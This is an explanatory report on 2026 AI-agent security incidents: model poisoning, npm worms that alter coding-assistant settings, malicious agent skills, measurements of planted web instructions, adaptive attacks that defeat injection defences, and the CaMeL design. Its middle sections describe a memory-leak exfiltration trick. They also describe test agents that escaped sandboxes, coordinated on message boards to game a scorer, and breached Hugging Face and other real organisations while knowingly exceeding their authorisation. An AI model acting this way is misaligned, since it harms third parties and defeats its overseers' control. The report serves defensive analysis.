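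Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues poisoned a model that anyone can download. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) puts the cost at under $100 and the number of malicious training examples at ten, while Vedomosti reports fewer than ten. The altered model appeared to work normally but could produce vulnerable code, even for tasks that were not in its training examples. The failure is transitive trust, because users trust a model when they trust the site that distributes it. Since the harmful material enters during training, an agent built on such a model could write unsafe code without reading a stranger's email or having access to private data.

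**Connectors that change after approval.** From mid-May to the end of June, PromptArmor tracked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Slack and Dropbox, without attacking them. Its report, *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, found that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed in that time. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and 21 connectors that could only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it. Another 283 began to add their own instructions to the model's context.

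A company that approved one of those 21 connectors as read-only had approved something different from what its employees were now using. This kind of mismatch develops after approval, and new notifications or a fresh request for consent would address it. Under 1% of connectors were affected, and many of the other changes may be harmless improvements. The headline figure of nine minutes covers all the connectors together, so it does not describe how often any one of them changes. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes.

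In the July work, the forged click and the poisoned model did not enter through content the agent read, and PromptArmor's study was not an exploit. Adversa AI's digest is therefore wrong to describe the work as four working exploits that all entered through such content, a claim that goes further than Constantin's.

A separate attack from the same month fits the trifecta much better. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got Claude's ordinary chat product to leak details from its memories of past conversations. Claude could also open web pages, which gave it a way to send data out. Anthropic allowed Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that hostile text could not make it build an address containing a secret. Adversa AI explains that Paul got around this with a series of alphabetical links. Each link looked ordinary, but the order in which Claude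 followed them spelled out the stored information.

In each of the four studies, software or a person went on trusting something without checking it again: a click, a stored note, a downloaded model or a connector approved in May. This pattern is more general than the trifecta, but it fits so many security failures that a company couldn't use it to decide what to repair. Anthropic would have to check who made the click, while the maker of an agent with memory would have to record where each note came from. A company that uses downloaded models needs evidence of how they were trained, and one that uses connectors needs to be told about changes before they take effect.

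## Criminal attacks and measurements in the wild

In 2026, criminals harmed companies and programmers by hiding malicious code in software packages and in the settings files of AI coding tools. Researchers have demonstrated indirect prompt injection on many products, but there is much less evidence that criminals have caused harm with it.

### The Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma worms

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web development tools. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises TanStack's own account. The malware, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, stole credentials and spread to more packages.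 The security company Mend counted 403 malicious versions across 172 packages within 48 hours, according to VentureBeat. Hive Security, a small blog whose figure deserves less confidence, reports that another wave on 19 May reached 323 packages.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) lists three known kinds of weakness that let the attackers in without an AI agent, all in the automated system that built and published TanStack's packages. The system gave too much privilege to a change proposed by a stranger. That change could then contaminate a cache of files that trusted builds used later. The attackers' code also read the system's identity token from memory, which let them publish malware under TanStack's name. This chain resembles those in earlier sections, with a build system in place of the agent. The system was a confused deputy, the cache carried hostile content into a later run, and programmers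 accepted the result because they trusted TanStack.

A related worm, Miasma, appeared on 29 May. The threat-alert company Dataminr reports that the worm compromised 32 Red Hat packages and 57 other npm packages, and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories (online project folders). On 24 June, attackers used one maintainer's account to update another set of packages in under three seconds, according to Microsoft, as cited in ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026).

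### What the coding assistants' settings files added

Coding assistants and editors read some of their settings from files inside a project. Mini Shai-Hulud changed these settings for Claude Code and VS Code so that its malware would run again, as Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* explains. A specialist quoted in SC Media's *New Mini Shai-Hulud attack targets npm ecosystem* says the credential stealer restarted with every Claude Code session. It also looked for AI tool credentials and MCP server settings. Uninstalling the infected package left the altered settings in place because they were in the project's own folder.

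On 3 June, Miasma also spread without using packages. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how attackers added a malicious program directly to GitHub repositories, along with five ways of starting it. Downloading an infected project did not run the program, but opening the project in one of the targeted tools could.

| Where the attackers put the trigger | What starts the program | Role of AI |
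|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings | The harness runs a command when a session opens | The harness runs it without a decision by the model |
| Gemini CLI settings | The harness runs a command when a session opens | The harness runs it without a decision by the model |
| Cursor rules | A standing rule tells the agent to run the program | The model has to follow the rule |
| VS Code settings | The editor runs a task when someone opens the folder | None |
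| The project's test script | A programmer or automated system runs the tests | None |

Of the five triggers, only the Cursor one is a prompt injection, so a model that ignored every hostile instruction would have blocked only that one. Requiring users to review start-up commands before Claude Code and Gemini CLI ran them would have blocked two more. The remaining two would have worked even on a programmer who had never used AI.

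The Miasma attack combined supply-chain compromise, transitive trust and state poisoning. The attackers used stolen tokens to change projects under the names of people who had the right to change them. In one Microsoft project, they used a real contributor's token and dated the change to 2020, which made it less conspicuous. Other programmers trusted the project because they trusted its owner, and the altered settings ran the malware each time they opened the project. In the 2025 GitHub Copilot flaw, an attacker had to get the agent to change its own settings, whereas the stolen tokens let the Miasma attackers change the settings themselves.

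SafeDep, which sells supply-chain security, found 123 repositories with the altered settings for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It calls this a minimum because GitHub's search covers only part of what the site stores. The count doesn't show how many people opened those projects, and SafeDep could not confirm how the attackers first got access to them.

### Confirmed victims of the worms

OpenAI confirmed that Mini Shai-Hulud had infected two employees' devices. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reports that the malware took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories, and that customer data was not affected. OpenAI had to replace the certificate that identifies its Mac apps as genuine, so users had to update them. OpenAI explains in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that it was still rolling out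 protections when the attack happened, including a minimum age for new packages, which gives other people time to discover malware before a company installs it.

An OWASP list of incidents, summarised by SC Media, includes the damage the worms did to OpenAI, Red Hat and Microsoft. The victims therefore included companies with large security teams. The list also includes a malicious package that an Anthropic test agent published, though no criminal was behind it.

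The total number of victims is unknown. Ox Security, a security software vendor, linked the first wave to 518 million downloads, but that figure reflects the popularity of the affected packages, not the number of infected computers. The public repositories where Miasma sent stolen credentials are better evidence of theft. SafeDep cites a count of 236 under one account and found more than 200 under another. These counts don't give the number of victims either, since one victim's data could fill several repositories.

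### Where the OpenClaw figures came from

OpenClaw, the agent that passed on hostile instructions in the AgentWorm experiment, became popular in early 2026. Its users can add skills, which are folders of written instructions that sometimes include programs, from a marketplace called ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that anyone with an account more than a week old could publish there. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers uploaded many malicious skills, imitating the names of popular ones and inflating download counts. The malware collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and keys for AI services.

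Articles and papers often repeat the resulting statistics without saying who produced them or what they count. The next table traces them through later studies, including *ASTELD* (2026), *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) and *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). It also uses figures from the security company Snyk and its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026).

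| Figure | First publisher | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Koi Security, on 1 February | ClawHub skills that Koi classed as malicious |
| 824 | Bitdefender according to *ASTELD*, Koi according to *ClawHub Security Signals* | Malicious skills after the marketplace had grown |
| 1,184 | Antiy CERT, by 5 February | Malicious skills from 12 accounts |
| 1,467 of 3,984 (36.8%) | Snyk | Skills with any security flaw |
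| 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) | Snyk | Skills with a critical flaw |
| 76 | Snyk's technical report | Highly malicious skills that Snyk confirmed by hand |
| 55,561 | Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices | OpenClaw installations visible on the internet |
| 12 | Holzbauer and colleagues | Working credentials left in 238,180 skills from several sources |

Snyk's figures show how easily security flaws can be reported as attacks. The title of Snyk's article, as Holzbauer and colleagues cite it, calls 1,467 skills "malicious payloads", but that count includes skills whose developers had carelessly left a key in the code. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, about a twentieth as many.

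Antiy's 1,184 skills came from only 12 accounts, one of which published 677. The total shows how easily a few publishers could upload skills in bulk, but is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Shodan's figure is the number of installations that someone could find, some of which may have been well protected. Holzbauer and colleagues' 12 leaked credentials are not specific to OpenClaw, and their itemised list adds up to 14. They also found that ClawHub was disclosing its developers' email addresses. None of these figures measures how many people had money or passwords stolen.

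**How the malicious skills worked.** *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3%) contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. It describes most of the sample, much of which came from a few large campaigns, as ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026), by contrast, reports that 91% of malicious skills contained prompt injection.

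The two percentages may partly describe the same text. "Install this first" is an old trick for deceiving people, and it counts as a prompt injection when an agent reads it. A few skills depended on an agent, such as those that rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals. But the more common instruction to install something could also work on a person, so a count of malicious skills does not measure how often an agent was deceived.

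### Planted instructions on the open web

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Google searched for phrases common in prompt injections, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles that explained prompt injection.

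Many of the real injections were jokes or attempts to keep AI systems away, and some tried to make assistants recommend a business. Google found a small number that tried to steal data and several that tried to delete a user's files, but most looked like experiments or pranks. It saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Comparing two months can't establish a long-term trend. Common Crawl omits most social media and any page behind a login, so the study would miss attacks in private email or on a company's shared drive. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers the study and similar findings that the security company Forcepoint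 published the same week.

The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections themselves.

Adding two other data sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 4,093 were meant to protect content or personal information from AI systems, 3,096 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's standing instructions. These counts may overlap because an injection can have more than one purpose.

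Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they could have missed disguised instructions and many in languages other than English. A hostile site could also show its instructions only to AI agents and send the archive a page without them. Their count is therefore a lower limit, and it is most likely to miss the more careful attackers.

### Scans of MCP servers and agent skills

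Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, covering npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results for the components that Ox flagged as suspicious:

| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

The percentages apply only to flagged components, so they do not mean that 22% of all MCP servers contain hostile instructions. If a scan covered 20,000 servers and flagged 1,000, 22% of the flagged servers would be 220, or 1.1% of the total. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many components Ox flagged, so readers can't calculate the actual share.

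The 0% for skills is also easy to explain, because a skill is mainly text for an agent to read and has less opportunity than a package to run code on installation. Ox found that 44% of skills, presumably of the flagged ones, contained instructions to send data out, but a harmless skill for posting messages has to contain them too.

Ox also reports that 82%, apparently of the flagged MCP servers, were malicious from the first version it saw. If that reading is right, warnings about later changes would miss most of these servers, though they would help with the connectors that PromptArmor tracked.

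OX Security has a commercial interest in these results, and its *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* advertises the company's products for controlling agents, MCP servers, skills and packages. The debrief's main claim, that instructions have become a way to attack agents without malicious code, is plausible, but independent scans are a better guide to how common such attacks are.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 active MCP servers on the internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. It reports tool poisoning in 47 (11.4%). This is a percentage of all tested servers, so it is not comparable with Ox's 22%. The 414 servers may also not be typical, since an earlier estimate put the number of MCP-related addresses on the internet above 21,000. Many MCP servers run privately or on a user's own computer, where an internet scan cannot find them.

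Holzbauer and colleagues carried out a much larger independent study of skills. Automated scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and marketplace. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one of them flagged 8,402, but all five agreed on only 33. The choice of scanner could therefore determine whether the same marketplace looks fairly safe or almost half malicious.

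Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether suspicious behaviour made sense in context. For example, a skill that reads passwords may belong to a password-management project. They examined 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, along with the surrounding code and documentation, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This is strong evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but more than 0.52% of flagged skills could be malicious. The check excluded skills from ClawHub, the site of the ClawHavoc campaign, because they had no surrounding GitHub project to examine. An attacker could also write convincing documentation, and the researchers reviewed only 18 projects by hand. They also found that 121 skills pointed to seven abandoned GitHub addresses that an attacker could have taken over. People had downloaded one of those skills 2,032 times.

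Scans for programming flaws also produce false alarms. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used an AI model to examine 19,000 MCP servers, and the model reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass left just over 15,000. Another model checked a random sample of 2,287 and kept only 438 (19%), which people then reviewed.

### Why a planted instruction is not yet an attack

A planted instruction causes harm only if an agent reads it, follows it and has enough privilege to carry it out. For one agent, the chance of harm is

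P(harm) = P(read) × P(followed if read) × P(enough privilege if followed).

Counts of planted instructions don't directly measure any of these probabilities. Khodayari and colleagues measured something close to the middle one by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 different injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 0.2% when they received the full response from the website, which often showed that the instruction was hidden. The 0.2% figure overstates the models' resistance because long inputs made some of them fail before they produced a usable answer.

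Suppose 10,000 agents read a page that tells them to send private files to a stranger. If 1.6% try to obey and one in twenty of those can both read private files and send them out, the attacker gets files from eight agents. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the tested models were only summarising pages and many of the injections asked for something harmless, such as random numbers. Agents with tools might also have safeguards that the test left out.

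The effects of instructions on agents are occasionally visible. The security company Aikido found 237 repositories containing skills with instructions for agents to run an npm package that did not exist. Aikido registered the name before an attacker could. After the usual burst of automated downloads on the first day, the package received one to four downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the skills. People could have caused some of these, but the continued downloads suggest that some agents do act on such instructions. The daily count was tiny compared with the number of repositories.

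A package worm's code runs when a computer installs or uses the package, whether or not it tricks an AI model, and a programmer's computer usually holds valuable credentials. This helps explain why the package worms had confirmed corporate victims within days, while thousands of instructions planted on web pages have produced hardly any.

### Are the attacks still mostly demonstrations?

The evidence fits fairly well with the view that most indirect prompt injection attacks are still demonstrations. Google found little sophistication in the injections on the web, and Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to extract secrets. Criminals do attempt injections elsewhere. *Adversarial deception* (2026), by the internet company Cloudflare, describes scripts the company discovered in March 2026 that contained hidden instructions meant to mislead its malware detection. Discovering these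 scripts does not show that anyone was harmed by them.

The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because people may not notice an injection if the agent still finishes their task, as GPT-5 usually did in the INFUSE tests. Public web archives also would not reveal the theft if the hostile text arrived by email.

Criminals already attack AI agents through their supply chain. OpenAI lost credentials, and attackers published malware under the names of Red Hat and TanStack. In ClawHavoc, criminals put effort into attacking an agent marketplace, although the losses are less well documented. In most of these cases, the attackers exploited people's trust in packages and projects, and used AI tools as a convenient place to hide or restart their malware. A company that protected its agents only against prompt injection would have remained exposed to nearly all of these attacks.

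Criminals also extended their methods to more AI tools within weeks. Mini Shai-Hulud altered the settings of Claude Code and VS Code in May, and Miasma added Gemini CLI and Cursor on 3 June. On 9 June, someone published what they claimed was Miasma's full toolkit, with versions for 15 coding agents, so other criminals no longer had to write their own.

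## Incidents in which agents crossed boundaries without an attacker

Criminals were behind the package worms, but agents have also broken into companies without any outsider telling them to. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered other organisations' real systems while working on tasks their own developers had set. These cases show which of the seven patterns remain when no attacker plants an instruction.

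### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work separately and without direct internet access. Instead, they found one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block risky cyber work to measure the models' full ability.

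Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

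The agents started with few permissions and gained more from what they found.

| Connection or credential | Why the agents could use it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| A shared login for OpenAI's internal package server | OpenAI gave it to many agents so that they could install software | A place to leave messages for one another and, after they exploited flaws in the server, the internet |
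| 14 Hugging Face user credentials | They were exposed in a public dataset | The ability to upload to Hugging Face |
| A customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | It required no login | A base outside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's own production credentials | The services that the agents broke into held them | Cloud accounts, private code, an internal network and company messaging |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

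The agents took little customer data for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company later said that the only customer content involved was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

Hugging Face wrote its first disclosure before it knew who was responsible for the intrusion. It described an "agentic attacker", counted more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. To the company, the intrusion looked much like a crime. Schneier asks why US authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

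Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the package server offline, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

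### Why the agents joined the attack

Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. Since hard tasks keep agents working longer, the effects of difficulty and working time are difficult to separate.

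OpenAI says the agents cheated by looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get it to accept an answer they had not earned. The researchers used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table shows the main results.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
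|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave several reasons, so the two accounts differ less than they first appear to. The scorer was the primary reason for about 60% of agents and solutions for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for their analysis, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

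The agents didn't need the intrusion even to cheat, because they had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents did respect some limits. One that had found email credentials asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner, and it complied when another agent vetoed this as social engineering. But such restraint was rare, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a person.

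### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April, which means Anthropic took about three months to discover it.

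The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, four of which affected the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about one run in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. The rate could be much higher among runs that reached the internet.

Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, explains that each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target to find a hidden string. Each was told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments run by a third party. The models therefore had permission to attack a target and a false description of what they could reach.

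This is a form of approval mismatch, because the evaluators had approved an attack on a simulated target and the attack reached a real one. In OpenAI's case, many agents recognised that they were leaving the authorised target, so correcting the description of the environment would have helped far less.

One of the Claude incidents spread beyond a single target. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI ran on 15 systems. A package can reach strangers' systems even if nobody decides to use it. For example, an exercise might refer to a dependency (a package that a program needs) that does not exist. An agent that can publish to a public registry could create it. A security company's scanner might then automatically install it to check for malware, which would run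 the code.

Programmers make mistakes in names, registries let people publish, and scanners have to examine new packages. Each of these is ordinary, but the combination causes harm, so this example is an unsafe composition. It also involves transitive trust if the scanner runs code merely because a registry has accepted it. Aikido prevented a similar sequence by registering an npm package that did not yet exist. The scanner's owner could run each package in isolation from other systems, and the evaluator could stop a test agent from publishing outside the test.

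### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. The agents had internet access, and the classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests were off.

About 8.2% of the runs included at least one unsanctioned action, and those runs averaged almost two such actions each. With only 122 runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 5% to 14%, even if the runs were independent.

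Both figures show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions in tests. The institute's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the tests differed too much to show that the models it tested are that much more dangerous. The institute gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's were meant to have none. The institute also counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they involved breaking into another organisation.

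### How these cases compare with injected attacks

EchoLeak, the theft of data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a useful comparison because an outsider's email supplied the harmful goal.

| | EchoLeak | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful goal | An outsider's email | Attempts to get a passing score | An authorised exercise that reached the wrong systems |
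| Excess authority | Copilot could read files that the sender could not | Agents shared a login and found exposed credentials | Agents had a route to the internet that the evaluators thought was closed |
| Transitive trust | The page trusted a Microsoft service that passed on requests | Agents acted on other agents' messages | Anthropic relied on a third party's environment |
| Unsafe composition | Copilot could read private data and display images | Permission to install packages also let agents communicate | Agents had permission to attack and a way to reach real systems |
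| Effect of perfectly separating instructions from data | It would have stopped the theft | Fewer agents might have joined | Probably none |

Unsafe composition explains only part of the Hugging Face intrusion. The first message boards needed no software flaw, because agents with an ordinary login could leave notes on a shared server. But the agents broke out and entered Hugging Face by exploiting flaws that nobody had permitted them to use. A check on combinations of permitted actions might have caught the message boards but would not have been enough to prevent the intrusion.

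An agent can be the confused deputy or the party that uses a deputy's privileges. In EchoLeak, the agent was the deputy, and a stranger used its privileges. At Hugging Face, the agents were in the position of Hardy's customer, and the deputies were ordinary services. Hugging Face's data-processing workers held production credentials and processed whatever datasets users uploaded.

Without an outside author, the authority gap also has to change from P(agent) minus P(author) to P(agent) minus P(task), where P(task) is what the assigned task authorises. A filter for outsiders' instructions would have had nothing to block, because OpenAI's evaluators wrote the tasks and its agents wrote the messages.

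These cases are evidence against the broad version of the single-root view, which holds that most of the danger would disappear if models could separate instructions from data. They do not refute the narrower claim that confusing the two is the root of prompt injection. Bhattarai and Vu's argument concerns hostile content that an agent reads, whereas the first agents at OpenAI began looking for a way to cheat before any other agent had written to them.

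The single-root view may explain part of what happened next. OpenAI names messages between agents as one of three causes, along with impossible tasks and persistence. Wijk and colleagues think some agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and better separation of instructions from data might have kept some of those agents out of the incident. But the most damaging posts contained information such as working credentials, which an agent can misuse without mistaking them for instructions.

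These incidents differ from attacks mainly in that the harmful plan comes from the agent itself. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings and getting answers in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Better labels on outside text would not correct that, but narrower privileges would help whether or not there is an attacker. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws the same lesson about privileges. It argues that exposed service credentials enabled most of what the agents did once they could run code, and recommends least privilege and credentials that expire quickly.

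Limits outside the model also give only partial protection. OpenAI had a sandbox and network controls, but its agents spent days finding flaws in them. An office assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email will usually stop if the mail server blocks the action, but a persistent agent with a goal of its own may look for a way around the block. The controls therefore have to withstand an adversary that is already inside the system.

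### What test settings say about ordinary deployment

The agents in all of these tests had instructions to attack something, and OpenAI and the UK institute had turned off safeguards that customers normally get. OpenAI also used some impossible tasks, very long runs and a model it never meant to release. An assistant that summarises mail has far less reason to look for a software flaw, so the rates from these tests do not apply to it.

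OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from one of its products, and reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x". The result is preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own product. OpenAI also attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the Codex harness in another. METR did not investigate how well safeguards work, though Wijk and colleagues think the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

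Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at large scale. Lowering the chance of a serious breach from 1% to 0.01% per run would still leave an average of one breach in 10,000 runs. Agents that communicate make this worse. One agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and hundreds of others then joined the attack. A breach rate measured on agents working alone would not include this effect.

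OpenAI also reports that automatic review in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it tested. In a product, the reviewer can block an action or ask the user about it. A flag that only notifies staff gives less protection, as the 27 June alert shows.

Some evidence suggests that the behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files it could not open, and it tried to compromise the package server to reach them. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. However, missing files and broken links are also common in office work,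 and testers can check how an agent responds to them without asking it to attack anything.

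## Tests of defences that remove one part of an attack

Testing a defence can also show which elements an attack chain needs. If the chain fails once the defence removes one element, it needed that element, at least in that setting. If the attack still works, either the chain did not need the element or the defence failed to remove it. A defence can also stop attacks by preventing the agent from doing much at all, so a good test counts the ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

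### Filters and model training

Most published defences try to stop the agent from following instructions in the content it reads. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the study that Willison described. Two of these defences target jailbreaks, and the rest mainly target prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

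The researchers replaced the usual fixed list of attacks with a loop in which a program writes an attack, tries it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next attack. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table shows the results of the automated attacks against some of the injection defences.

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
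|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to set trusted and outside text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text for attacks | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | 71% |
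| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The first two defences had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%. Fixed tests mislead because the attacks predate the defence and were often written for other models, and the defence's designers may have learned from similar examples. A real attacker sees what failed and changes it. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could serve the user. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this attack, because the agent already treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

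People did even better than the programs. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded 100% of the time. This compares the combined results of hundreds of people with those of one program, so it does not show that a typical person beats the search.

The tests favoured the attackers, who could use large amounts of computing power and, when attacking a filter, received its confidence score, which an outsider might not see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The defences did not reliably remove prompt injection, so the results cannot show how much the rest of an attack chain depends on it.

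MetaSecAlign's largest model was also in the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, where attacks succeeded far less often against every model. The competition's success rate counted every attempt, while a search probably counts as successful if it finds one text that works.

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests has persisted with newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's attacks against groups of agents with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this result does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers who could try repeatedly beat it about a fifth of the time.

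### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do, so it does not depend on a model recognising that text. The design develops an earlier idea of Willison's and uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and never reads outside content. A quarantined model that cannot call tools reads it instead.

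Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to her colleague Ben.

1. The privileged model reads her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the summary to Ben.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label recording where the text came from and who may read it.
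3. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the interpreter gives the summary the email's label.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy on whether information with this label may go to Ben.

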